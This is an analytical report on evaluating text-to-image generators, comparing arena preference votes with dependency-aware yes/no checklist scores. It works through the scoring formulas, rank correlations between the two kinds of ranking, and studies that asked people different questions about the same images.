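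Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, while the other three ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. If normalising means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, then when two equally strong models compete, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time. The correction moved Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh, and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth, but the leader stayed first. Arena later extended the method to cover an answer's emoji count and emotional tone.

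Remeli and Hardt applied the same kind of correction, with the same four features, and their rankings hardly changed. This is most likely because they asked for the correct answer, and a judge looking for that has less reason to reward headings than a person saying which answer they like. Arenas ask about preference, so the larger shifts that LMSYS found are the better guide for them.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational. A longer answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and a correction for length would then remove some real quality along with the padding. The group proposed randomised trials to separate quality from padding.

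It is unclear whether Arena applies style control to image generators. Its text-to-image page of 12 October 2025 had the label "Remove Style Control", with no explanation of which features of a picture the control covered, and the label may be part of a page design shared with the chatbot rankings. The Arena changelog from late April to October 2026 contains no mention of style control for images. In May 2026 the company added terms to correct two other biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation. It listed the corrections as covering the text, vision, search and document arenas, but not image generation.

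An image version would be harder to build. A program can count words and headings, but scoring a picture's beauty would require another model, which would have its own biases. Some prompts also ask for a particular look. If a user requests soft dawn light, correcting for that light would penalise the generator that followed the instruction. Even a perfect correction for looks would leave a score that combines adherence with everything else voters care about.

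### Preference as the thing to measure

The defenders' last argument is that adherence matters only as far as it helps people get what they want, which a vote measures directly. They argue that a user who picks the more attractive of two posters, even though it shows an extra loaf, hasn't made a mistake, because the user wanted a picture they would like. LMSYS made a similar point about chatbots, writing that for human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it."

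The case for vote rankings is stronger than it may look because prompts often express poorly what their writers want. One prompt that Arena published specifies an album cover with a "subtle watercolor texture" and, a few lines later, a photorealistic look. No picture can fully satisfy both, but the person who wrote the prompt can look at two covers and say which one suits the song. Another prompt describes a woman eating in her kitchen and ends with a remark that certain dishes are easier to generate than others, which reads like a chatbot's advice pasted in with the prompt. A checklist built from such text may test a generator on details that the user never thought about.

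This argument is hard to reconcile with style control. If the ranking is meant to measure preference, it should reflect a taste for attractive formatting, and removing its effect makes the ranking worse. LMSYS published scores both with and without the correction, which lets readers choose but also amounts to admitting that one number can't serve both purposes.

Preferences also depend on what the picture is for. A voter loses nothing by choosing a poster with a misspelt headline, but a bakery that prints five hundred copies of it has to throw them away.

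Voters must also have noticed what they were choosing, since someone who never counted the loaves has expressed no preference about the fifth. The defenders' case therefore holds only if most voters would stand by their choices after seeing a list of each picture's errors. Arenas don't test this. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, checking for errors affected overall marks, which suggests that some voters would change their minds.

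## The case for scoring images with yes/no checklists

The main attraction of a checklist is that the judge model must answer specific questions, such as "Are there exactly four loaves?", about details a voter looking at the bakery poster may never check. It also means no one has to decide which of two posters is better, or how much a wrong clock matters compared with good lighting.

Narrow questions also depend less on taste. Two people who disagree about which poster is better can still agree that the cat is on the wrong side of the jug. A checklist doesn't guarantee correct answers. Paid raters who used one in the study by Hosking and colleagues missed many errors, but their questions were broad. To rule out inconsistency, a rater had to compare the text with the whole request, whereas "Is the cat black?" concerns one visible fact.

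### From TIFA to DPG-Bench

CLIPScore was a popular automatic measure of adherence before checklists. A network called CLIP turns the prompt and the picture into two lists of numbers, and CLIPScore measures how similar the lists are. The result is one number for the whole picture, which doesn't show whether a colour is wrong or an object is missing.

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaced that number with a set of questions. For one prompt, "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean," OpenAI's GPT-3 picks out the elements (dog, wet, standing, beach, next to, ocean) and writes two questions for each, such as "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?" Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program discards a question if the two models' answers differ. People checked 1,000 of the remaining questions and found only seven unreasonable. A judge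 model then answers the questions from the picture, and the score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones.

The researchers built a test of 4,081 prompts this way, averaging 10.5 words and about six questions each. To check whether the scores measured adherence, they had people rate how well 800 pictures matched their text, on a scale from 1 to 5, and told them not to focus on image quality. TIFA's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with these ratings, against 0.33 for CLIPScore. This comparison favours TIFA somewhat, because the guidelines told raters to base their mark on how many elements the picture missed or misrepresented, which is close to using a checklist. It also compares TIFA only with CLIPScore, not with votes.

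Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, usually shortened to DSG, found several faults in such questions and set four requirements for a good list:

- Each question covers a single fact. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" fails this test, because a no could mean the wrong colour or no motorcycle.
- The questions cover everything in the prompt and nothing else.
- No two questions cover the same fact, since duplicates give that fact extra weight.
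- The judge answers a question only if its precondition holds.

TIFA deliberately breaks the rule against duplicates by using two questions per element, so that the score depends less on the wording of either. On a sample of 30 prompts, experts judged 65.4% of TIFA's questions to be unique, compared with 97.5% of DSG's.

The rule about preconditions keeps contradictory answers from judge models out of the score. A judge may answer no when asked whether a picture contains a motorcycle, then yes when asked whether the motorcycle is blue. Cho and colleagues have a language model break the prompt into its smallest facts, an idea they take from the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on the meaning of sentences. The language model turns each fact into a question and lists which questions depend on which. If the judge finds no motorcycle, every question about the motorcycle counts as a no.

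The researchers tested this rule with PaLI, the best of their three judge models. PaLI's answers matched people's on 73.8% of questions with the rule and 65.2% without it. Some of that gain may come from the study's design, because the researchers told the human annotators to mark a question as invalid when its object was missing. But the rule barely changed how well PaLI's scores for whole pictures correlated with people's 1-to-5 ratings (0.571 with the rule and 0.570 without it).

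In *ELLA*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to longer prompts with DPG-Bench, whose 1,065 prompts average 67 words, compared with 17 in DSG's own set. GPT-4 wrote the prompts, mostly by adding objects, attributes and relations to short ones from earlier tests, and people then checked them. GPT-4 also wrote the questions and their dependencies. Each generator makes four images per prompt, and the scoring follows DSG.

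The published scores give an idea of how much the dependency rule can matter on longer prompts. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, the leader at the time, scored 83.5% overall but between 88.4% and 91.0% in every question category. An ordinary average of the category scores couldn't be lower than all of them. According to Hu, Wang and colleagues, the overall score follows the DSG rule, while the category scores simply average the questions. The rule therefore probably accounts for most of the gap.

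The same researchers asked 20 people to rank pictures from several systems, once for adherence and once for appearance. The new system they were promoting ranked first for adherence and about level with SDXL for appearance. People can evidently rank the two qualities separately when asked, but arena voters aren't asked to.

### The parallel in text generation

Researchers who test chatbots arrived at the same method. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each starting with the word "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. This instruction is split into eight questions, including whether every review is one sentence long and whether the summary has two sentences.

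The marking is strict. If one of ten reviews runs to two sentences, the answer for all ten is no. A bakery poster with five loaves would fail the question about number as completely as one with forty.

Qin and colleagues call their score the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio, or DRFR:

DRFR = Σ r_ij / Σ m_i

Here m_i is the number of questions for instruction i, and r_ij is 1 if the answer meets requirement j of that instruction and 0 otherwise. The sums run over the whole test, so an instruction with eight questions counts for more than one with three. A model that meets all three requirements of a simple instruction and four of the eight in the hotel example has a DRFR of 7/11, or 0.64. TIFA and DPG-Bench score each prompt and then average the scores, which would give (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75. Two checklist scores may therefore differ simply because one gives more weight to long prompts.

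The paper argues against rankings built on pairwise choices, on the grounds that the number of comparisons needed for N systems grows with N². This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a Bradley-Terry model can rank eleven systems without votes on all 55 pairs. The paper's objection to overall scores is stronger, because a single score doesn't show why it was given, and evaluators find it hard to agree on one when an answer meets only some of the requirements.

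To test this, three experts marked answers from five language models, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the yes/no questions. They agreed more on the questions, particularly for the harder instructions. They had already read each answer before reaching the questions, which may explain part of the improvement. But Hu, Liu and colleagues saw a similar difference with pictures. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.67 for their 1-to-5 ratings and 0.88 for answers to the individual questions, though on a different, smaller set of pictures.

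Li and colleagues reported a similar advantage for pairwise choices over separate scores. Yes/no questions and pairwise choices therefore both do better than overall scores, but none of these studies compared the two methods with each other.

Unlike the image tests, InFoBench had human experts write the questions for its harder instructions and a second expert check them. It gives every question equal weight. *TOWER* (Tree Organized Weighting for Evaluating Complex Instructions, 2024) uses the same instructions and questions but has a language model arrange them in trees, so some requirements can count for more than others.

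### The dependency-aware algorithm

The version that Ban and colleagues published in 2026 keeps DSG's dependencies and applies them to the arena's longest prompts. It works as follows:

1. The decomposer reads the prompt, without any picture, and writes the questions. Its instructions tell it to check one attribute per question, to cover every important detail and to add nothing that the prompt doesn't mention or imply.
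2. For each question, the decomposer lists the questions that it depends on, known as its parents. A question about an object's colour has one parent, which is whether the object is there at all. A question about how two objects relate has two.
3. The judge model starts with the questions that have no parents, the roots, and works down. If any parent has failed, the question fails too, and the judge doesn't need to look. Otherwise a yes earns 1, while "no" and "irrelevant" earn 0.
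4. The score is the share of questions that earned 1.

The questions and their links form a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that each link runs one way, from a precondition to the question that needs it. "Acyclic" means that no question can be its own precondition, even through a chain of links. The decomposer builds the graph once for each prompt and the researchers store it, so every generator is scored on the same questions.

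Write Q for the set of questions about adherence and y_q for the mark on question q. Then

y_q = 0 if any parent of q has a mark of 0

y_q = 1 if no parent has a mark of 0 and the judge answers yes

y_q = 0 in all other cases

score = (1 / |Q|) × Σ y_q

where |Q| is the number of questions and the sum runs over all of them. A failure passes down the whole graph, because a question that fails for want of a parent then fails its own children.

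Given the researchers' example prompt, "A red cat sitting on a blue chair", a generator might draw a red dog on a blue chair instead. A careless judge might then apply questions about the cat to the dog.

| Question | Parents | Judge's answer without the rule | Mark on a flat list | Mark with the dependency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cat in the image? | none | no | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Is the cat red? | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 |
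| 3. Is there a chair in the image? | none | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Is the chair blue? | 3 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? | 1 and 3 | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | | 4/5 | 2/5 |

A checklist with no dependencies between questions gives the dog 0.8. A picture of a red cat on a green chair would also get 0.8, although most people would say that it came much closer to the prompt. The dependency rule leaves the green chair at 0.8 and lowers the dog to 0.4. Cho and colleagues also tried dropping the dependent questions instead of counting them as failed. The dog would then score two out of three, because only three questions remain when there is no cat.

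The rule changes the score only when the judge makes a mistake. A careful judge would answer no or "irrelevant" to questions 2 and 5 even without the rule, so the flat list would also give 2/5.

It also means that some questions matter more than others, even though each is worth one mark. If the cat is missing, the picture loses three of its five marks, while a picture with the wrong colour loses only one. Hu, Liu and colleagues gave their human raters similar guidelines, which treat a missing object's attributes and actions as lost too. The effect is large on the arena's ordinary prompts. In the random sample that Ban and colleagues collected, the question with the most direct children has about six on average, so a picture that fails it loses about seven of its roughly 18 marks.

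A checklist gives more weight to the things a prompt describes in more detail, which may not be the things the user cares about most. If a bakery poster leaves out the cat the prompt asked for, it loses the mark for the cat and also the marks for the cat's colour, its white paw and its place beside the jug. A misspelt headline would probably lose only the mark for the exact words.

### What a list of answers offers

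The most practical benefit of a checklist is that it shows which parts of a prompt a generator gets wrong. Hu, Liu and colleagues sorted their questions into twelve categories and found that Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, did well on colours and materials but poorly on shapes, counting and spatial relations. Scores also fell rapidly once a prompt named more than five objects, animals, people or foods. When the researchers ran the same kind of test on real photographs with captions, scores stayed fairly level however many things the caption named. This suggests that the judge could assess crowded scenes and that the drop came from the generators.

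Checklist answers can also show which generator suits a particular job. Recraft-v4 scores well below gemini-3-pro-image-preview-2k on Arena-T2I Hard as a whole, but Ban and colleagues found that it scored higher on the test's 45 portrait prompts, 0.881 to 0.835.

A checklist score also measures a model without comparing it to others. Even the leading system on Arena-T2I Hard, for example, fails about one question in seven. A developer can test a new model without waiting for thousands of human comparisons. The score applies only to the prompts, questions and judge used, and its usefulness depends on how accurate the judge is and how well the decomposer split the prompts into questions.

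Anyone who doubts a checklist score can check it question by question, which isn't possible with a preference vote. One arena prompt asks for the Hindu god Vishnu with eight arms, seated on a throne under a peepal tree, with the goddess Lakshmi on his lap and a particular object or gesture for each hand. Ban and colleagues gave a generator's attempt to three judge models, each of which answered 33 questions twice, once all together and once one at a time. In all six runs, the judges found that Lakshmi was missing, so the two questions about her pose failed automatically. They disagreed about whether Vishnu had exactly eight arms. Gemini 3 Flash answered no in both its runs, while two of Alibaba's Qwen models answered yes in all four of theirs. A reader can settle this by counting the arms in the picture.

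The same example shows how one answer can determine the marks for other questions in the graph. When Gemini 3 Flash answered all the questions together, it answered no to whether there were four arms on each shoulder, so all eight questions about the hands failed under the rule. When it answered the questions one at a time, it passed the arms but still failed seven of the eight hands. The disputed answer about the arms therefore removed only one mark from the hand questions, but it could have removed all eight if the hands had been right.

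Finally, supporters argue that an image gets no points just for looking good, because Ban and colleagues leave questions about appearance, such as whether the cat has realistic fur, out of the adherence score. A beautiful picture of a dog scores no higher than a clumsy one if the judge keeps to the questions.

The checklist does count appearance when the prompt specifies it. The Vishnu prompt includes warm, ethereal lighting and a serene expression with compassionate eyes. Each became an adherence question, and the answer was yes in all six runs. When a prompt has many such phrases, the score again depends partly on taste, and a generator that makes everything look polished will easily do well on those questions.

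The separation also means that an adherence score doesn't reflect faults in details the prompt didn't mention. If the baker on the poster had six fingers on one hand, the poster could still meet all twenty requirements, because prompts rarely specify the number of fingers, though a voter would probably notice the extra one. Ban and colleagues therefore don't present the checklist as a complete measure of quality, and when they use it to train generators, they combine it with a reward model trained on human preferences.

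## How far vote rankings and checklist rankings disagree

Vote rankings and checklist rankings agree a good deal. Across the eleven systems that Ban and colleagues tested, the Spearman correlation between the arena order and the adherence order is about 0.65, which is too high to justify the abstract's phrase "fail to predict". With only eleven systems, though, the true correlation could be almost anywhere from negligible to nearly perfect. This correlation and the others for the eleven systems were calculated for this report from the published scores.

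### The correlation and its margin of error

Spearman's correlation is based on places in a ranking, not the sizes of the gaps between them. It is calculated from the squared difference between each system's place by arena score and its place on adherence. Two systems tie for fifth on adherence, so each counts as 5.5.

| System | Place by arena score | Place on adherence | Difference, d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
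| gemini-3-pro-image-preview-2k | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-image-1.5-high-fidelity | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| grok-imagine-image-20260306 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| gemini-2.5-flash-image | 4 | 5.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| hunyuan-image-3.0-fal | 5 | 10 | −5 | 25 |
| imagen-4.0-ultra-generate-001 | 6 | 8 | −2 | 4 |
| wan2.6-t2i-v2 | 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| imagen-4.0-generate-001 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 1 |
| gpt-image-1 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
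| recraft-v4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| ideogram-v3-quality | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 76.5, and with n = 11 systems the formula gives

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 76.5 / (11 × 120) = 0.65

The Pearson correlation between the scores themselves, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, is 0.69. Its square is 0.48, so a linear fit on adherence scores accounts for just under half the variation in arena scores.

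The two rankings put 14 of the 54 untied pairs of systems (26%) in opposite orders. Ten of those 14 pairs include Recraft or Hunyuan. Remeli and Hardt found only 6% to 9% of pairs reversed on four of their five text tests and 20% on the fifth, though their models differed far more in ability than these eleven do.

The margin of error comes from a standard approximation, Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale so that errors are roughly symmetrical:

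z = ½ × ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)) = 0.78

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), or 0.35, so a 95% interval for z runs from about 0.09 to 1.47. This corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Even this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the eleven systems as independent draws from a larger population. Four of them come from Google and two from OpenAI, and systems from one company probably share strengths and weaknesses.

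With so few systems, each one matters. Removing a single system moves the correlation to anywhere between 0.54 (without Ideogram, or without the leading Gemini model) and 0.79 (without Recraft). Removing two or three can produce almost any conclusion:

| Systems included | Number | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 0.65 |
| All except Recraft and Hunyuan | 9 | 0.89 |
| All except the top two and the last by arena score | 8 | 0.1 |

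The second row can't be used to defend votes, nor the third to criticize them, because both subsets were chosen after the results were known. The second row leaves out Recraft and Hunyuan, which contribute 61 of the 76.5 in the sum of squares, so its correlation was bound to be higher. The third row leaves out three systems that hold nearly the same places in both rankings, so its correlation was bound to be lower.

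The last row does illustrate a real effect, restriction of range. The eight remaining systems lie within 61 arena points of each other, so the highest would beat the lowest in only about 59% of votes. When systems are that close, small differences in taste or in the mix of prompts can reorder them, and the correlation with any other measure falls. This matters to buyers, who are more likely to be choosing between two good systems than between the best and the worst. But eight systems are too few to show how large the problem is.

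### What a gap in rank is worth

Differences in rank can exaggerate a disagreement. Recraft is 29th on the public leaderboard, fourteen places below Hunyuan, but Hunyuan would be expected to win only 56 of every 100 votes between the two, which is nearly even. Recraft scored 18 percentage points higher than Hunyuan on the checklist.

A straight line fitted to the eleven systems gives a rough estimate of how far the two measures disagree. On that line, each extra percentage point of adherence goes with about 3.8 more arena points. Recraft's adherence advantage over Hunyuan should therefore have put it about 67 arena points ahead and won it 60% of the votes between the two, but it gets 44%. The gap in this extreme case is about 16 votes in a hundred, which is substantial but much less dramatic than a fall from fourth to 29th.

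Similar rankings can also hide a disagreement about how far apart two models are. The leading Gemini model and Grok rank first and third by votes, and first and second on adherence. Gemini leads by 74 arena points, enough to win about 60% of votes. But their adherence scores are almost identical, at 0.855 and 0.849, so the checklist didn't capture whatever made voters prefer Gemini's pictures.

### Different prompts as well as different judgements

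The bigger difficulty is that the arena scores and the adherence scores rest on different prompts as well as different kinds of judgement. Either difference could make a system change places. Laid out as a grid, the comparison fills two of four boxes:

| | Ordinary arena prompts | Very long, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | the public leaderboard | missing from the comparison |
| Checklist | missing from the comparison | Arena-T2I Hard |

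Arena scores agree about as well with the older checklist tests, which use shorter prompts, as with the hard test. Their Spearman correlation is 0.67 with DPG-Bench and 0.62 with DSG. This suggests that prompt length doesn't explain the disagreement, but the evidence is weak because most systems score so nearly alike on the older tests that small errors could reorder them. The results for individual systems are more informative. Hunyuan comes last of the eleven on DSG, so its trouble with adherence isn't confined to very long prompts. Recraft is only eighth on DSG and sixth on DPG-Bench, so its high rank does seem to depend on hard prompts.

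Another way to judge the effect of prompts is to compare two *vote* rankings that used different prompts and voters. ByteDance, which makes the Seedream image generators, did this in *MEF* (2025), short for Magic Evaluation Framework. It collected votes on 377 prompts of its own and compared the resulting scores with those from Artificial Analysis for the same eleven systems. It reports a Pearson correlation close to 0.8, which it calls strong agreement.

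The agreement is looser in rank order. The Spearman correlation with Artificial Analysis, calculated from the same scores, is 0.70 for ByteDance's public voters and 0.55 for its expert panel. Luma's system, for example, was fifth with both of ByteDance's groups and last at Artificial Analysis. Two rankings built entirely from votes can therefore disagree about as much as the arena and the checklist do. The correlation of 0.65 between the arena and the checklist doesn't prove that votes and checklists measure different things, because differences in prompts and people could be enough to produce it.

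### Studies that kept the images the same

A cleaner test is to ask people different questions about the same images. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, and they directly compare yes/no questions with pairwise choices, which the earlier studies of scoring do not. They generated images from 2,000 prompts with four systems (Imagen, Muse and two versions of Stable Diffusion) and collected about 108,000 human answers in four formats. Raters scored an image from 1 to 5, labelled each word of the prompt as matched or not, answered a DSG checklist, or chose between two images side by side.

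The side-by-side format asks raters to compare images, as an arena vote does, but on adherence to the prompt rather than preference. The preprint *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) reproduces the screen, which asks "Which image is more consistent?" with the prompt. Because all four formats measure adherence, the study can show whether the form of the judgement changes the ranking, but not whether asking about preference does.

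The rating format mattered a good deal for comparing single images but much less for ranking systems. On the prompts that raters judged most consistently, checklist scores picked the same image as the side-by-side choice in about 72% of pairs. The two formats never put two systems in opposite orders. Four systems were compared in six pairs on two sets of prompts. The checklist and the side-by-side choices gave the same result in nine of these twelve comparisons, and in the other three only one format found a significant difference. Contradictions occurred only with the 1-to-5 or word-by-word ratings, on the set of prompts taken from existing collections. On those prompts, for example, both kinds of rating put Imagen below the older version of Stable Diffusion, while the checklist and the side-by-side choices put it above.

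Wiles and colleagues also found that raters agreed less on side-by-side choices than on the checklist's yes/no questions. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was between 0.57 and 0.75 for the checklist and between 0.39 and 0.60 for the side-by-side choices. Side-by-side choices may still be more consistent than marks out of ten.

If people who are asked about adherence give similar rankings in either format, any large gap between arena and checklist has to come from what arenas ask, from the prompts or from the raters. Google tested the effect of the question when it evaluated its own generator. For *Imagen 3* (2024), it compared six systems in pairs and put three questions to raters separately:

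- With the prompt on screen, which image would they prefer to see if they were using the tool?
- With the prompt on screen, which image better captures its intent, ignoring defects and, unless the prompt mentions it, style?
- With no prompt, which image is more appealing?

The preference question is close to an arena vote. On the largest set, 1,600 prompts from professional designers, Imagen 3 won clearly on both preference and adherence, while Midjourney v6 was very slightly ahead on appeal. On a set of 170 prompts, Midjourney led on appeal by a large margin, but Imagen 3 had a slight edge in preference, with four systems close together. So when different systems led on appeal and adherence, the one that led on adherence also led on preference. Google was ranking its own product. In its December 2024 test, all three questions put the same system first, a newer version of Imagen.

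*Finding the Subjective Truth* (Christodoulou and Kuhlmann-Jørgensen, 2024), a much larger study by Rapidata, a company that gathers ratings through mobile apps, collected over two million votes from 144,292 people on images from four systems. The study scaled its Bradley-Terry scores so that each row adds to 100. A system's chance of beating another is its score divided by the sum of the two scores.

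| Question | Flux.1 | DALL-E 3 | Midjourney | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which image do you prefer? | 29.86 | 24.17 | 23.98 | 21.99 |
| Which better reflects the caption? | 27.36 | 26.76 | 24.48 | 21.40 |

The models are in the same order in both rows, but the rankings agree less closely than this suggests. DALL-E 3 would beat Midjourney in only 50.2% of preference votes, so their order there is close to chance. The gaps between models also differ across the two rows. Flux would beat DALL-E 3 about 55% of the time on preference but just under 51% on adherence.

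More importantly, raters didn't see the prompt when they answered the preference question, so the top row measures looks rather than overall preference. The study supports a narrower point in the defenders' favour, that the better-looking systems of 2024 also tended to follow prompts better. It used short prompts such as "A yellow colored giraffe", and a technical fault spoiled Stable Diffusion's images for 19 of the 282 prompts.

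ByteDance's study is the most useful of the group because it has both real preference votes and separate scores for each quality on the same pool of images. A trained panel scored six of the study's systems from 1 to 5 on prompt following, structural accuracy (whether bodies and objects are put together properly) and aesthetic quality.

| System | Public vote score | Expert vote score | Prompt following | Aesthetic quality |
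|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,067 | 1,205 | 4.52 | 3.17 |
| Seedream 3.0 | 1,084 | 1,178 | 4.23 | 3.39 |
| Imagen 3 | 1,031 | 1,100 | 3.96 | 3.12 |
| Ideogram 3.0 | 1,007 | 1,078 | 3.91 | 3.07 |
| Flux 1.1 [pro] | 992 | 1,011 | 3.48 | 3.15 |
| Midjourney V6.1 | 989 | 1,000 | 3.36 | 3.38 |

The experts' votes rank the six generators in the same order as the prompt-following marks do, and the public's votes swap only the top two. Calculated from the table, the Spearman correlations between votes and prompt-following marks are 1.0 for experts and 0.94 for the public. The correlations with aesthetic marks are 0.14 and 0.26. Midjourney came last with both groups, although its aesthetic marks were within a hundredth of a point of the best.

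The order alone can't show that prompt following decided the votes, because structural accuracy ranks the six systems identically. *MEF* therefore includes a regression that predicts the winner of each contest from the marks. Starting from two evenly matched images, it estimates how much a one-standard-deviation improvement in each quality would add to an image's chance of winning:

| Voters | Prompt following | Structural accuracy | Aesthetic quality |
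|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 12.5 points | 0.7 points | 7.1 points |
| Experts | 37.7 points | 14.2 points | 10.9 points |
| Designers | 26.0 points | 10.0 points | 22.1 points |

Prompt adherence counted most in every group, though aesthetics counted nearly as much for designers. The ranking also depended on how much the systems differed in each quality. Their scores spanned 1.16 points for adherence but only 0.32 for aesthetics, so adherence separated them far more. If systems all followed prompts equally well, the same voters would rank them by aesthetics.

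The two kinds of ranking disagreed on some types of prompt. Midjourney was 13th overall on the public leaderboard but tied for fifth in art. Among experts, prompt following had its lowest regression weight for art prompts.

ByteDance, like Google, was ranking its own product, which came first in the public vote. The experts who voted came from the same panel as those who gave the marks, and their criteria for choosing a winner included prompt following. That probably strengthened the match for experts, but it can't explain the match in more than 100,000 votes from the public version of the site unless those users followed the same criteria.

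On images from the same prompts, preference mostly agreed with adherence, contrary to what the critics would predict. But these prompts were much easier to check than the ones in dispute. Each ByteDance prompt has one to four capability labels, such as quantity or style, while Arena-T2I Hard averages about 30 questions per prompt.

### The experiment that would settle it

The missing test would collect votes and checklist answers on the same images, made from hard prompts. Two easier steps could come first, and each would fill one of the empty boxes in the grid. Ban and colleagues already have checklists for 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the arena, and used them to test models they had trained. Running the eleven systems on those prompts would give adherence scores for ordinary requests. Arena could also refit its scores using only votes on long prompts.

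The full experiment would start with the eleven systems' images for the 310 hard prompts, or 3,410 pictures. Eleven systems make 55 pairs, so showing every pair on every prompt takes 17,050 comparisons. It takes about 540 votes to distinguish a true win rate of 56%, such as Hunyuan's over Recraft, from an even split, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two votes on each comparison would give 620 votes per pair of systems and 34,100 altogether, which is under 1% of the votes on Arena's image leaderboard in December 2025.

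A different group of people would have to answer each question. One group would vote as arena users do, a second would say which image follows the prompt better, a third would judge appeal without seeing the prompt, and a fourth would work through the checklist. Nobody should vote after using the checklist, because Hosking and colleagues found that looking for errors changes people's overall marks. A full human checklist would need over 100,000 answers, so a judge model could give most of them while people checked a sample.

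Choosing the voters is harder. When Google ran pilots with prompts of more than 100 words, it found that checking every detail was "too challenging and cumbersome for human raters", so it had them compare each image with a reference photograph instead. The prompts in Arena-T2I Hard are about four times that length. *TIT-Score* (2025) shows that people can judge adherence to long prompts after training. Its 15 annotators learned a common set of adherence criteria and compared images from 13 systems, and a winner needed at least 75% of the votes cast for either image. But training people to check details removes the habit that the experiment should measure. The best voters would be ordinary arena users, ideally judging prompts they had written themselves.

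The analysis could use individual pairs of images, which would give thousands of data points where the published table gives eleven. If P is the chance that a voter picks image A over image B, a simple model is

log(P / (1 − P)) = a × (F_A − F_B) + b × (L_A − L_B)

where F is the share of requirements that an image meets, L is its appeal to people who haven't seen the prompt, and a and b are the weights that voters give to each. Fitting the model separately to ordinary and hard prompts would test the critics' claim directly. If they are right, a should be much smaller on the hard prompts, and Hunyuan should go on beating Recraft there. If a holds up and Recraft wins, the disagreement in the published table came mainly from comparing different prompts.

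## Why appearance can outweigh adherence in a single judgement

The two-term model in that proposed experiment also helps to explain how a better-looking picture can beat a more accurate one. Written as a probability, it is the Bradley-Terry formula with each picture's score split into two parts:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × (F_A − F_B) + b × (L_A − L_B)))

Appearance can decide a vote because voters give appeal a large weight, because the images differ more in appeal than in adherence, or because voters miss a difference in adherence.

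### Weight times difference

Suppose appeal, like adherence, runs from 0 to 1, and voters care twice as much about adherence as about appeal (a = 4, b = 2). A plain picture with an appeal of 0.5 competes with two prettier ones, each with an appeal of 0.7. These numbers are invented.

| Opponent | Plain picture's adherence | Opponent's adherence | Adherence term | Appearance term | Plain picture wins |
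|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretty but careless | 0.90 | 0.60 | +1.2 | −0.4 | 69% |
| Pretty and nearly as accurate | 0.90 | 0.85 | +0.2 | −0.4 | 45% |

Voters weigh adherence and appearance the same way in both contests, but in the second one the pictures differ so little in adherence that appearance decides the vote. On the arena's scale, the plain generator would lead the careless one by about 139 points and trail the prettier one by about 35. With these weights, the plain picture must meet two more of the bakery poster's twenty requirements than its prettier rival to get an equal share of the votes.

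This holds arithmetically for any pair of weights above zero, but how much it explains depends on how far real systems differ. On DPG-Bench, ten of the eleven leading systems scored within 0.023 of each other. With a = 4, a gap that size moves only about two votes in a hundred, so on such prompts even voters who cared mainly about accuracy would rank the ten largely by appearance. But in ByteDance's study, the systems differed much more in prompt following than in aesthetics, and the votes mostly favored the systems that followed prompts better.

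On hard prompts, though, this explanation counts against the critics. Long prompts spread the leading systems further apart on adherence, so adherence should influence votes more. Recraft's adherence on Arena-T2I Hard was about 0.18 higher than Hunyuan's. With a = 4 and equally attractive pictures, Recraft would win about 67% of the votes there. If appearance still outweighs adherence on long prompts, either the pictures differ greatly in appeal or something is weakening the adherence term.

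### Details that voters don't notice

A voter can only penalise a mistake they have seen. Let q be the chance that a voter notices any given missed requirement. The adherence term then becomes

a × q × (F_A − F_B)

Suppose each voter checks six of the prompt's requirements at random before choosing. If the prompt has six requirements, the voter checks them all, so q is 1. If it has more, q is 6 divided by the number of requirements. The table repeats the comparison between the plain picture and the pretty but inaccurate one for prompts with different numbers of requirements.

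| Requirements in the prompt | q | Adherence term | Plain picture wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.00 | +1.20 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.30 | +0.36 | 49% |
| 31 | 0.19 | +0.23 | 46% |

The careless picture is just as careless in every row, but it goes from losing badly to winning slightly more than half the time.

The decline depends on the assumption that voters react to the errors they notice as a share of the whole prompt. If they instead mind each error equally, however long the prompt is, the adherence term would stay the same, because six checks turn up about 1.8 more errors in the careless picture at any length. It wouldn't grow even with 31 demands in the prompt, when the careless picture has about nine more errors than its rival.

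Real voters notice some errors more easily than others. Anybody would notice a bakery poster with no baker in it, but chipped paint on a bicycle is easy to miss, so q differs for each requirement. A generator that gets the main subject right and the small things wrong would lose fewer votes than you would expect from its adherence score.

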